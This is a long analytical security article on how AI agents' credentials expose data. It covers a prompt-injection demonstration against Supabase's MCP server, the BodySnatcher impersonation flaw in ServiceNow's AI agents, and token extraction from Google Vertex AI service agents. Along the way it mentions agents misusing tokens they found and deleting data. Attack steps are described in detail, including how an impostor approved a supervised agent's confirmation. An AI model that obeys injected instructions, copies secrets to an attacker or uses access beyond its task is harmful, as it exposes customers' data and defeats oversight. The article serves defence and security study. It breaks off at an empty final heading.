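Supabase's databases run on Postgres, an open-source database system. Postgres has a feature called row-level security, which lets a table's owner set rules, or policies, for which rows each user may read or change. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to a condition that Postgres adds to every query. Suppose the shop's policy lets signed-in customers read their own tickets. When Ana's app requests all tickets, Postgres returns only those where the customer is Ana, which in this case is ticket 1. The same request returns tickets 2 and 3 for Ben and an empty list for a visitor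 who has not signed in. Even if the shop's programmer forgot to filter the results, the app would not show anyone another customer's messages.

Every request also carries an API key. According to Supabase's *API keys*, the key identifies the application and not the user, who signs in separately. Ana's and Ben's phones therefore send the same publishable key. Anyone can extract it from the app, and Supabase expects this. Requests with that key run under one of two restricted database roles, depending on whether the user has signed in, and the shop's policies apply to both. Older projects use a key called "anon" for the same purpose.

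The service_role key instead gives the caller a database role, also named service_role, with an attribute that makes Postgres skip the policies. If a program sends the same request for all tickets with this key, it gets tickets 1, 2 and 3, and it can read the shop's other tables too. Supabase is replacing the service_role key with secret keys, which use the same role. Supabase compares the publishable key to one taped to a building's front door that opens only the lobby, and the secret key to a master key that the owner keeps in a pocket.

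Some programs need a key that bypasses access rules. A nightly job that counts unanswered tickets has to read all of them, and no customer is signed in while it runs. A backup has to include every row. Supabase recommends secret keys for jobs like these and for back-office tools that check the user's authorization first. In each case the programmer has decided in advance what the code reads and where the result goes. The counting job only adds one to a total for each of Ben's messages, whatever he writes in them.

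Server code can also give up the exemption for a single request. If the request carries a signed-in user's token along with the secret key, Postgres applies that user's policies. The shop's server could count tickets with full access and fetch Ana's tickets with only Ana's access, much as Tymshare's compiler could "switch hats". This works because a programmer decided in advance which authority each request needs, but nobody can do that for an agent's queries.

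### General Analysis's demonstration

General Analysis built its scenario for the test, and no customer's data leaked. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes the set-up. A developer has connected the coding tool Cursor to a project through Supabase's MCP server, which gives agents tools for managing Supabase projects. One tool runs any command in SQL, the database query language. The project stores customers' support messages in one table and integration tokens that customers must not see in another.

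An attacker files a ticket containing a prompt injection addressed to the agent. Later the developer makes an ordinary request, asking Cursor for the latest tickets, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions. It reads the table of integration tokens and adds the contents as a new message in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker can read them.

If Ben had been the attacker at the shop, he would have needed only to write to his own ticket and read the replies, as every customer can. Row-level security would have worked as designed throughout. It would have stopped Ben from reading the tokens himself, but once the agent, acting as his confused deputy, had copied them into his ticket, it would have let Ben read them there and hidden them from Ana.

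Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) states that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. But a victim might not notice a leak, because the queries would come from a legitimate developer's connection. The post's author admits to first wanting to dispute the set-up, which no security team would approve. But many of Supabase's customers build alone with AI tools, have no security team and work directly on the database their real users depend on. The author therefore accepted that the scenario was realistic, although Supabase had the most reason to call it contrived.

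### Which role did the agent use?

In a passage Willison quotes, General Analysis says Cursor operated the database through service_role. Supabase confirms that the server ran at "a higher privilege" but does not name the role.

Supabase's documentation suggests that the MCP server used a role other than service_role. In the instructions from May 2026, a developer connects the server by logging in to a Supabase account or supplying a personal access token, without a service_role key. Supabase also warns there that the server works with the developer's own permissions. According to Supabase's *Postgres Roles*, service_role belongs to the interface that applications use, while queries that a developer runs in Supabase's dashboard execute as "postgres", a role with administrator privileges. The MCP server's SQL tool does much the same job as the dashboard, so it probably used postgres too, but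 the documentation doesn't establish what the server did in July 2025.

The theft works with either role, because postgres is also exempt from row-level security, but anyone trying to prevent such a theft needs to know which role the agent used. A company that blamed the service_role key might revoke it and find that the agent could still read everything. The documentation suggests that the agent had inherited the developer's account access, as Kiro had at Amazon, and not a server's key.

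Supabase also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, and says the protections "remain fully enforced". This is correct in a narrow sense, because Postgres enforces the policies together with their exemptions. But the agent's role was exempt, so the policies would not have kept a shop's tokens out of a customer's ticket.

### The lethal trifecta

A few weeks before the demonstration, Willison (2025) had described how such a theft is possible in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to send information out, an attacker who controls that content can have the agent fetch the data and send it to them. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, advises users to avoid combining all three.

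In the Supabase test, the credential let the agent read the private integration tokens and write to a ticket that the attacker could open. The attacker supplied the untrusted text, which the agent read through the same connection. Willison notes that most attacks of this kind depend on a user who has connected several MCP servers, whereas Supabase's server alone could provide all three elements (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out), as GitHub's had before it.

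An agent that can update tickets in a company's database can send information out of the company, because customers can read the tickets. A cautious developer might stop an agent from sending email or opening websites but still let it update tickets, because they are the company's own records. The agent's database permissions don't show that customers can read the tickets.

Supabase's reply lists Willison's three elements, then restates them in "technical terms" as a language model that interprets instructions, tools it can call autonomously, and private data. This version omits untrusted text and a way to send data out, and it would describe nearly every agent connected to a company's database. Willison's version is more useful to developers because they can remove one of its elements and still have a working agent.

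### Read-only mode and project scoping

When General Analysis published the test, Supabase already had a read-only mode, which it had introduced mainly for people who worried that an agent would delete or alter data. According to Supabase, the server in this mode runs SQL as a database user that cannot write, and switches off its other tools that make changes, such as the one that deploys code. At the shop, the agent might still follow the instructions in Ben's ticket and read the tokens, but Postgres would block it from adding the reply, whether or not the model recognised the trick.

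The agent would still have the tokens in its conversation, and Cursor may have other tools. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can pass on stolen information, even by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. Supabase says prompt injection remains the main concern in read-only mode.

Read-only mode probably doesn't restore the row-level rules either. According to Supabase's documentation, read-only queries run as a user called "supabase_read_only_user". The file *supabase cloudnativedb*, a third party's 2023 copy of Supabase's database set-up, lets that user read all data and exempts it from row-level security. If Supabase hasn't changed this since, a read-only agent at the shop can still read every customer's tickets.

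Project scoping limits the connection to one of the developer's projects. Without it, the server can reach all of them, so a ticket at the shop could lead the agent into the database of another business the developer works for. Scoping would not have prevented the theft in the test, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same project.

Developers can also switch off groups of tools, and an agent that cannot deploy code has one fewer way to send data out. But the SQL tool alone is enough for the theft, and the agent needs that tool or a similar one to read the tickets. Supabase leaves only the storage group off by default, and says this is to reduce the number of tools.

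The developer has to make sure these limits are on. In July 2025 Supabase's documentation included a sample configuration that was read-only and limited to one project, as Willison acknowledged. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server* is an October 2026 copy of the documentation, adapted to Snap's cloud. It shows a sample address with neither limit, next to a warning that all projects will be accessible if the developer doesn't select one. Supabase recommends both limits, but the basic address in its instructions also omits them. A developer who pastes that address and logs in gives the agent write access, which the test relied on.

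### Permissions in the token

Read-only mode and project scoping are settings in the MCP server's web address, and the token behind the connection may allow more than those settings do. An agent that found a broad Supabase token in a file, as the PocketOS agent found a Railway token, could call the API directly and bypass the server's limits, though any limits on the token itself would still apply.

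In September 2025 Supabase announced plans for access tokens with "explicit tool-level and data-level permissions". Part of this now exists. According to Snap's copy of the documentation, developers who connect an automated pipeline should create a token for one project, with only the permissions that the enabled tools need. Supabase says a read-only query needs only one permission, database_read. If the shop's agent had a token with only that permission, it could not post to Ben's ticket even by calling the API directly.

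The permission covers the whole database, though, and the shop would want to let the agent read tickets but not integration tokens. Postgres has long let administrators make that distinction by creating a role and granting it access to one table. Supabase also advises customers to create a separate database user for every service that connects. But none of the MCP server's documented settings lets the developer choose a restricted role.

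Some connections cannot use narrow permissions. Certain MCP clients require the developer to register an OAuth application by hand, and in both May and October 2026 Supabase instructed developers to give that application write access to every available scope. Supabase says it will add finer scopes.

Supabase also publishes a second MCP server, which connects an app's own users through the same interface as the app, and row-level security applies there. If an agent read Ben's ticket while signed in as Ben, an instruction to fetch the integration tokens would fail because Ben has no access to them. This setup nearly follows the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The setup doesn't suit the developer in the test, who wanted the latest tickets from all customers and so needed more access than any one customer had.

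### Wrapped results and approval prompts

Supabase's MCP server also adds an instruction around the results of each query, telling the model not to follow commands inside them. Supabase tested this wrapping on less capable models, which are more susceptible to injection, and experimented with a separate model that looks for dangerous content. It concludes, under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", that both measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. At the shop, the wrapping makes the agent less likely to obey Ben, but an agent that does obey can still read and write as much as before. Ben can also keep filing tickets with different wording until one works. For this reason, Willison is suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

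Most programs that use MCP servers, including Cursor, can ask the user to approve each tool call, and Supabase tells developers to keep this on. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets and saw a query for integration tokens might well stop it. But Supabase expects users to tire of the prompts, and warns that an attacker may push the revealing part of a command off the screen. Some coding tools are also moving towards fewer prompts. In 2026, Willison reported in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, its coding agent Claude Code seldom stops for approval.

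By October 2026 Supabase's server could ask for confirmation before it ran SQL that it classified as destructive. This might have helped in a case like PocketOS, but it would presumably not catch Ben's theft, which reads one table and adds a row to another. According to Snap's copy of the documentation, some programs answer these confirmations automatically, and a developer can switch the confirmations off in the server's address.

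Supabase suggests that companies running the language model themselves use a design called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One processes the tickets but cannot use tools. The other plans the actions without receiving the tickets' text, so Ben's instruction never reaches the model that could carry it out. A developer using Cursor cannot rebuild the product this way, and Willison says the same of users who assemble their own sets of tools.

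### Real data or test data

A developer can connect the agent to a test copy of the database with invented or disguised records, so that it has no customer data to leak. In September 2025 Supabase called this the real fix and told customers never to connect agents directly to production data. Branching, Supabase's tool for making separate development copies, requires a paid plan, which may deter the solo developers who most need it.

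Supabase has since softened its advice. In May 2026 it wrote "Don't connect to production" and described the server as designed only for development and testing. The October version allows a connection to production when the task requires evidence from there, if the developer limits the connection to one project, uses read-only mode and asks for as little data as possible. This is more realistic, since a developer who wants to know what customers complained about this week cannot find out from invented tickets. But it again gives the agent access to the private data, and the developer then depends on the partial measures to protect it.

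### New keys with the same exemption

Supabase began replacing its older API keys in 2025, for reasons mostly unrelated to agents. The service_role key was valid for ten years, and a customer could not replace it without disrupting other parts of the project. Under the plan in Supabase (2024), a project can have several secret keys, or none, and the owner can revoke one instantly by deleting it. New projects were to come without the old keys from November 2025. In existing projects, the old keys still work until the owner disables them. Supabase's *Migrating to publishable and secret API keys* now says they will be deprecated in early 2027, later than the company had planned.

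These changes help mainly when a key leaks. A company can give each server program its own key and replace only the leaked one. Supabase also rejects secret keys sent from a web browser. However, it recognises browsers by a label that the caller supplies, and it admits that an attacker can use a stolen key from other tools.

None of this limits what a secret key can do. The key still uses service_role, so an agent that held it could read all three tickets and the integration tokens. None of the MCP server's listed tools gives an agent this key, and the one that retrieves keys returns only publishable ones. But Supabase tells developers to store the secret key in a ".env" settings file, which is usually in the project's folder, where a coding agent may be able to read it.

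## A chatbot integration extended to AI agents: ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells a platform on which large organisations handle IT support, staff requests and similar internal work. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could give orders directly to AI agents at companies that use the platform. The attacker in the Supabase test, by contrast, had to plant a message and wait for an agent to read it. At ServiceNow's customers, the outsider could get in through a chatbot integration that ServiceNow had designed before it had agents, using a secret that was the same at every customer and the email address of the employee to impersonate. Costello demonstrated this attack, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher, and nobody is known to have used it against a real company.

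### Fixed workflows behind an outside chat

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can only run workflows that developers have built in advance, which ServiceNow calls topics. Employees can phrase a request however they like. According to ServiceNow's *Natural Language Understanding (NLU) topic discovery in Virtual Agent* (2024), the software compares each message with sample phrases for a list of intents, each of which leads to one topic. For example, "What is the status of my request?" starts the topic that looks up IT tickets. If several intents fit, the employee picks from a short list. If none fits, the chatbot searches for help articles or apologises.

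Many employees would rather ask in Slack or Microsoft Teams than log in to ServiceNow, so the company offers the Virtual Agent API, which connects its chatbot, Virtual Agent, to outside chat platforms. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Virtual Agent API* (2026), the outside platform's bot forwards the employee's message, ServiceNow authenticates the bot, and Virtual Agent handles the request. ServiceNow then sends the answer as a separate message to an address the customer configured beforehand.

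Each outside platform has a "provider", a record in ServiceNow that determines how to authenticate incoming messages and identify who wrote them. ServiceNow can authenticate messages with a static secret that the bot sends each time. In the older design each customer had its own secret, so one stolen from one company would not work at another. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) tells the customer's administrator to generate the secret or click a button that does so.

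The secret identifies the bot, but ServiceNow also has to identify the employee who is typing, because employees may have access to different records. It does this through account linking. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) explains that, for Slack and Teams, the platform takes the email address from the person's chat account and looks for an employee profile with the same address. The person has already logged in to the chat program, and ServiceNow relies on that login. A company can also connect its own bot. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes in a guide to the API that such a bot sends the user's email address with the message, and that ServiceNow links the user to the matching profile after authenticating the provider.

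Anyone who steals this integration secret can act as any employee they name, whereas a stolen password lets a thief act as only one. The arrangement was sensible while only the company's own bot held the secret, because the bot passed on the address of whoever had actually logged in.

A thief who had the secret could only run topics. They might file a ticket or order a laptop in a colleague's name, and a carelessly built topic could allow something worse. But the answers would go to the company's bot, not the thief, and no wording could make a ticket-status topic create a user account. The credential gave too much access, as did that of the backup program that copied customers' notes for six years, but in both cases the fixed workflow made most of that access unusable.

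### The same channel, opened to agents

Now Assist AI Agents is a newer ServiceNow application for building and running AI agents on the platform. To let agents made elsewhere work with these, ServiceNow added new providers to the Virtual Agent API. These providers kept the static secret and the automatic linking, and AppOmni found two faults in how ServiceNow had set them up.

ServiceNow shipped the new providers to every customer with the same secret, which never changed. Anyone who learned it at one company could use it at every other company where the providers were active. The providers also linked accounts by email address alone, without requiring a second factor such as a code from the employee's phone. AppOmni supposes ServiceNow wanted to spare users the extra step.

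Chen's guide shows that linking by email was not new. It had been tolerable because each customer had its own secret. Once all customers shared one secret, only the email address distinguished an administrator from a stranger. Colleagues, suppliers and anyone else the administrator has emailed know that address.

The chatbot started an agent through a topic, as it did any other task. An internal topic took the caller's request, used a planning step to divide it into subtasks, and ran an agent to carry them out. Unlike the chatbot's existing workflows, which were fixed, this one depended on what the sender asked for.

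ServiceNow required a login at the interface it intended for outside agents. But that interface only converted each request into the format of the Virtual Agent API and placed it in the same queue. Costello worked out the format and sent a request directly through the older Virtual Agent API, where the shared secret was enough. As with Railway's undo, whether the safeguard applied depended on which interface the caller used.

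Customers had little chance of noticing this. ServiceNow did not let them open the internal topic in its design tool. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel with the AI features switched on. Costello found that an agent could run as long as it was active and the caller had the necessary permissions.

### From a chat message to an administrator's account

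ServiceNow supplied example agents with the application. One of them, the Record management AI agent, had a tool that could create records in any table. The platform stores user accounts and role assignments as records, so the agent could give a user the administrator role.

Chen explains in a post on the platform's security controls that an agent inherits, by default, the permissions of the user who invokes it. The platform should therefore have refused an ordinary employee who asked the agent to create an administrator, so Costello impersonated an existing administrator. Costello sent the shared secret and an administrator's email address with a request to create a user and give it the administrator role. Costello then set a password for the new account through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in.

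The attack might still have failed because assigning the role requires the identifier that the platform gives the new account, and the attacker could not read the agent's answers, which went to the preconfigured address. Costello asked the agent to create the account and assign the role in a single request, and the agent used the identifier from the first step in the second.

The tool also ran in supervised mode, in which an agent asks for confirmation before it acts. Costello could not see the question but knew that it would come, so he waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. The same reply worked when the agent asked about the role. Chen recommends supervised mode to ensure human oversight of sensitive actions, and it may well catch an agent that has misunderstood a real administrator. Here the impostor could approve his own request, because the agent accepted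 confirmation through the same channel and under the same borrowed name. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked for confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself. At ServiceNow, the confirmation also needed to require proof of the requester's identity.

AppOmni warns that a stricter login page might not have stopped the attack. Requiring single sign-on, where one central login controls access to all of a company's systems, might have kept the new account out. But the attacker could have told the agent to change the login settings first, or worked through the agent without ever logging in.

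### Dates, severity and known use

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. On 30 October the company fixed the systems it hosts and told customers by email. It kept its short advisory on a customer portal until 12 January 2026, when it published the flaw as CVE-2025-12420, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Stack reports that ServiceNow told Costello it had waited because customers who run the software on their own servers needed time to install the update.

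ServiceNow rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8 on an older version of the same scale. According to AppOmni, customers received the example agents only when they installed the AI application, so Costello's claim to TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk, because all of them receive the example agent by default, is too broad. Still, nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications, according to Knowles's *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (2026).

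CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation in January 2026, and that entry still stood in November, according to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026). The same page lists a score of about 53% from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, so the score doesn't mean that anyone has seen an attack.

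But an attack before the fix could have been hard to recognise. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor. The agent worked by impersonation; delegation would have kept a second identity visible. An investigator would therefore see that an administrator had asked for a new account. Costello suggests looking for an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs and an outside email address on the new account. If an attacker only read records through an agent, the network address would be the only one of these clues, because there would be no new account.

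### The fixes and AppOmni's advice

ServiceNow replaced the providers' credentials and removed the Record management agent from customers' systems. Either step would have stopped Costello's demonstration from working. AppOmni's account doesn't make clear whether each customer now has its own secret. If customers share one, its discovery could put them all at risk. AppOmni calls the changes "point-in-time fixes" because customers may have built the same pattern into their own integrations, or may build an equally powerful agent.

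AppOmni's first recommendation is to require a second factor whenever a provider links an outside user to an account. This would have stopped the impersonation even if the attacker had the secret. ServiceNow lets customers require a second factor for any provider, but the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. The measure suits an employee in Slack, who can confirm once on a phone. These providers were created for outside agents, though, and it suits an agent less well if the agent calls at night when nobody is there to confirm.

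AppOmni also wants someone to review every agent before it goes into production. ServiceNow's management tool, AI Control Tower, can hold an agent back until a designated "AI steward" approves it. A steward might well question an agent that a colleague had built to write to any table, but probably wouldn't have questioned an example supplied by ServiceNow. Costello conceded to The Stack that customers' hands are "quite tied" and that they mostly rely on the vendor to fix such a problem.

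The advice to retire unused agents fits this case best. An active agent could run without being deployed, so a forgotten example agent was as useful to an attacker as one in daily use. AI Control Tower marks agents as dormant after more than 90 days without use, and an administrator can then deactivate or delete them. Switching off the Record management agent would have prevented the demonstrated attack, but not the impersonation or the misuse of a customer's other agents. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it benefits when customers worry about them, but none of this advice requires buying the product.

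In December 2025 ServiceNow introduced role masking, which restricts the roles an agent inherits. *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (ServiceNow, 2026) explains that an agent acting as its caller receives only the caller's roles that also appear on the agent's own list. If an agent for sorting tickets has only the ticket role on its list, it should be unable to appoint an administrator even when a real administrator asks. This applies least privilege to a borrowed identity, and it would limit an impostor just as it limits the real user. The protection depends on how short the list is, however, and an agent meant to manage any kind of record would need a long one.

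Role masking doesn't apply to agents that run under their own fixed identity, which ServiceNow calls an "AI user". Chen recommends this option for agents that need different or greater permissions than the person calling them. An outsider could then impersonate any employee with permission to call the agent, and wouldn't need to impersonate an administrator. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent would have powers that the people using it lacked.

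### How much did the agent add?

AppOmni claims more broadly that AI agents "significantly amplify" the effects of traditional security flaws. It also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a claim that is hard to check and that benefits AppOmni commercially. The amplification claim is easier to test because AppOmni describes what an attacker could have done with only some parts of the exploit.

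With the shared secret alone, a caller could talk to the chatbot only as an unknown visitor. Linking by email was no use to an outsider without a valid secret. With both, the outsider could pose as any employee, but AppOmni describes the net risk at that point as "relatively minimal". The worst use it found was to have the chatbot pass a message to a human support worker, such as a request for a new contractor's account, that would appear to come from an administrator. If the support worker replied with a question, the attacker would never see it. A person still had to decide whether to create the account, a check that no longer applied once the agent could create the account itself.

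On this comparison, the agent accounts for nearly all the difference between a phishing message and control of the whole system. But the outsider could not have reached the agent if ServiceNow had given each customer its own secret and checked the employee's identity properly. The harm required both the agent and these authentication flaws, so it can't sensibly be divided between them by percentage.

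The agent's judgment played almost no part. It received a clear request from someone the platform identified as an administrator, and administrators are entitled to create accounts. Nobody had hidden an instruction in a document, and the agent did not misread its task, as the one at PocketOS did. A better model would probably have complied too, unless someone had trained it to treat such a request as suspicious.

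The danger came mainly from the tool, which could create any record in any table. If a developer had put a conventional workflow with the same ability on that channel, an impostor could have done much the same damage without a language model. But a developer would be unlikely to offer such a workflow through a chatbot, because the author of a workflow knows which table the job requires. It is harder to predict which tables a general-purpose agent will need, and a general tool saves the developer from having to choose them. The model also made the attack easier by turning plain sentences into the right steps and handling the identifier that the attacker could not see.

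ServiceNow's classification of the flaw partly supports AppOmni's view. ServiceNow filed it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" rather than as an authentication failure, although the description in the catalogue entry doesn't mention agents and states only that an outsider could do what the impersonated user was entitled to do. TechInformed points out that the standard definition of that category already includes the risk that extra privileges can amplify other weaknesses. Any program with more privileges than it needs can have this effect, and agents are a new and common example.

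An attacker can also do great damage on the platform without an agent. The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) reports on flaws from August 2026 with the highest possible severity score, which could let outsiders run code or reach data without logging in. Fadilpašić's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (2026) reports that two months earlier, someone had apparently abused a faulty part of ServiceNow's API to reach customers' data. BodySnatcher, by contrast, began with access to a chat window, which gave an attacker little until the chat was connected to an agent. An intruder who already had an administrator's full login would have gained far less from the same agent.

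AppOmni's separate research on the same product, in which every login was genuine, is better evidence for its claim. CyberScoop describes how a user with few permissions could hide instructions in a data field. When an agent working for a more privileged colleague later read the field, it had other, more powerful agents carry out the instructions. The attack worked with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on, and relied on default settings that grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation.

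## A cloud platform's default service account: Google Vertex AI

When a company deployed an AI agent on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems, Google gave the agent one of Google's own service accounts as a credential unless the company chose otherwise. In 2026 two security companies published studies of what that account could access. Both studies were demonstrations, and neither reported an attack on a real customer.

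### Credentials without passwords

A program running in the cloud often needs other cloud services, such as file storage. Cloud platforms let it use them without a key saved next to the code. Keys in files leak, and the PocketOS agent found its token in a file. Instead, the customer attaches a service account to the workload, meaning the program together with the machine or container that runs it. When the program needs to call another service, it requests a token from the platform. The platform has a record of which account belongs to that workload, so it returns a short-lived token without requiring a password.

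Google's version of this is the metadata service, an internal address where programs inside the workload can get a temporary access token. This leaves no permanent key to steal. However, the platform checks only where the request comes from, so any code in the workload can get a token for any purpose, and the token carries all the account's permissions. This is a particular risk with agents, because they may use tools that strangers wrote, and some write and run their own code. It matters little when the developers wrote all the code and know what it does.

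### Accounts that Google manages

In Google Cloud, customers manage some service accounts, while Google creates and manages others, called "service agents", so that its services can work with customers' resources. Service agents are accounts, not AI agents. One, for example, lets Google's logging service write logs into a customer's storage. Google automatically grants roles to many service agents. The console's permissions page hides them unless an administrator ticks a box, and Google tells customers, "You can't access them directly."

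That arrangement makes sense if only Google's code uses the account. But Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents, ran the customer's code under a service agent. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of its access control guide, does explain the general principle that a running resource has an identity separate from its creator's. That identity may have permission to read everything in the same project's Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A project is the unit in which a customer groups its cloud resources.

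Google Cloud's *Workload Manager service agents*, which covers another product, says that service agents' roles contain the minimum permissions they need to function. A role can meet that standard for a hosting service and still give an individual agent far too much access. Suppose a company keeps product manuals, payroll files and database backups in three storage buckets (containers for files) in one project, and deploys an agent that answers customers' questions from the manuals. Google can't know in advance which bucket the agent will need, so a default that works for every customer has to cover all three.

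### Unit 42's double agent

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a test agent for its study *Double Agents*. The researchers used Google's development kit and gave the agent a tool that requested the workload's credentials from the metadata service. After deployment, any call to the agent triggered the tool. The reply contained a token for the default service agent, along with the account's name, the project that hosted the agent and the token's scopes.

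With this token, the researchers could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. At the company with the three buckets, they could have read the payroll files and the backups. The storage permissions they report don't include changing or deleting files, so the heading "From Agent to Storage Admin" overstates what they obtained. They also write that an agent could compromise an entire Google Cloud environment, but they did not demonstrate this. A backup or settings file might contain a password to other systems, depending on what the customer had stored.

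The agent's developers wrote its tool to extract the token, so the study doesn't show how often a benign agent would misuse the account, or whether prompt injection could make it do so. In Unit 42's scenario, a company installs a ready-made agent from a stranger, believing it to be useful. This is plausible, since developers already share agents freely. Such a company would have a malicious program inside its systems whatever account the agent ran under, but the default account determined how much the program could read.

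Even if no one stole the token, an honest agent with this account could become a confused deputy. If the manuals agent had a tool that opened files in any bucket, a customer could ask it for a payroll file, and the account would allow the request.

### Inside Google's own projects

The service agent's token also gave access to some of Google's own private repositories, which an ordinary customer account could not open. The researchers had noticed the repositories' names in the logs while deploying the agent. These repositories hold container images, the packaged software from which Google starts the hosting service. The researchers downloaded images that form the core of the service and listed others they had not known about. The account presumably had this access because deployment uses the images, although that would not explain why it could see unrelated ones.

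Google runs each deployed agent in a separate Google-owned project, and the token also gave access to the storage there. One file named another restricted bucket, but Google's servers denied the researchers access to it. Another file held the agent's code in Python's "pickle" format, and loading a pickle file can run commands hidden in it. Unit 42 warns that someone who altered this file might take over the agent, but did not test this.

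The most serious possibility was that a customer's token could let someone change the images from which Google starts other customers' agents. Google confirmed to Unit 42 that it has controls, which nobody can override, to prevent the service agent from altering production images. Google therefore exposed only its code and internal names, which may help an attacker look for other flaws but don't give one customer control over another.

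### Scopes and permissions

The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default they did not let an agent on the platform read a company's email. A request succeeds only if both the token's scopes and the account's permissions allow it. Scopes determine which Google services the token may be used with. Permissions determine what the account may do with each resource, and Google Cloud records them in its identity and access management (IAM) system.

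The service agent's token had the scope for Gmail, but nobody had given the account access to a mailbox. Unit 42 accepts that this is "an effective security boundary". Access to a document may come from an ordinary employee rather than an administrator. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* tells customers to share a Google Sheets file with a related service agent's email address, as they would with a colleague, if they want the agent to read it. Until someone shares the file, a Drive scope does not let the agent read it.

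Unit 42 nevertheless calls the scopes, which customers could not edit, a "structural security weakness". The objection is reasonable, because a narrow scope still protects a company after someone grants an account too many permissions. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, describe an example from another part of Vertex AI in *Double Agent*. The service agent there had permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which might have let an intruder move from one account to the next. The researchers extracted the agent's token and tried this, but the attempt failed because the token's scopes did not cover such operations.

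| Request | Does the scope allow it? | Does the account have permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's agent reads a storage bucket | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Unit 42's agent opens an employee's Gmail | Yes | No, by default | Fails |
| XM Cyber's intruder requests another account's token | No | Yes | Fails |

### From a viewer's account to a service agent

Unit 42's scenario assumed a developer who had permission to deploy an agent. Shparaga and Hasson examined what someone with fewer permissions could do and found two ways to reach a service agent.

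The first requires permission to update a deployed agent. The researchers replaced an agent's currency conversion tool with one that also opened a remote connection to the agent's machine. The hidden code ran when the agent used the tool, so a legitimate user could trigger it by asking for a conversion. The connection gave the researchers access to the same default account that Unit 42 had obtained. They list its permissions as including read access to storage, the agents' chat sessions and their memories, which are notes an agent keeps between conversations. According to Google Cloud's list of permissions, the account can also change and delete memories, so an intruder could presumably plant false ones.

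The second involves Ray, not an AI agent. Ray is software that spreads machine-learning work over a group of computers, and Vertex AI can run it for customers. Someone with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could click a link in Google's console and get a command line on the group's main computer, with full control of it. From there they could obtain the token of the service agent attached to that computer and use it to read and change the company's files in storage and data in BigQuery.

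Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google's answer has some merit for the update route. On any cloud platform, someone who can rewrite a program can normally use the account it runs under, and permission to replace a live agent's code is a significant permission.

But Google adds a check when the account belongs to the customer. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* tells developers who deploy an agent under their company's own service account to obtain a role that permits this. An administrator can therefore refuse to let a developer run code under an account that can read payroll data. Google lists no such step for the default service agent. The reply is even less convincing for Ray, since few administrators would expect a role called "Viewer" to include full control of a computer.

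Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to restrict who may update agents and to withhold the Ray permissions from anyone who doesn't need the computers. Both measures reduce how many people can reach the account, but not what it can do. Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber sell security products to cloud customers, so they benefit from alarming findings, but Google does not dispute the access either company describes.

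### Bring your own service account

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended "bring your own service account", in which the customer creates an account, gives it only the roles the agent needs, and specifies it when deploying the agent. At the company with the three buckets, the account would get a general role for using the platform and permission to read the manuals. Unit 42's agent could still extract the token, but it could read only the manuals, which the company's customers were meant to see anyway.

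This is probably the most useful single step for a company that already has agents on the platform, though least privilege remains hard to apply to an agent with a broad goal. A company can lose much of the benefit by using one account for all its agents. If one agent needs the manuals and another needs payroll, the shared account would let each agent read both.

The default account can also gain access over time. Google tells customers that they can add roles to the service agent if their agents need more than the default permissions. Every agent in the project that uses the default shares this account, so a role that an administrator adds for one agent also applies to the others.

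A developer may not know which account an agent is using. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named oumaima had deployed an agent that was refused access to another service, and asked how to find out which identity it was running under. One reply referred oumaima to Google's support staff. Another identified the default service agent and suggested granting it the missing permission. That would probably have solved the problem, but fixes like this can add permissions to a shared account without anyone reviewing what all the agents that use it can now do.

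### The default in late 2026

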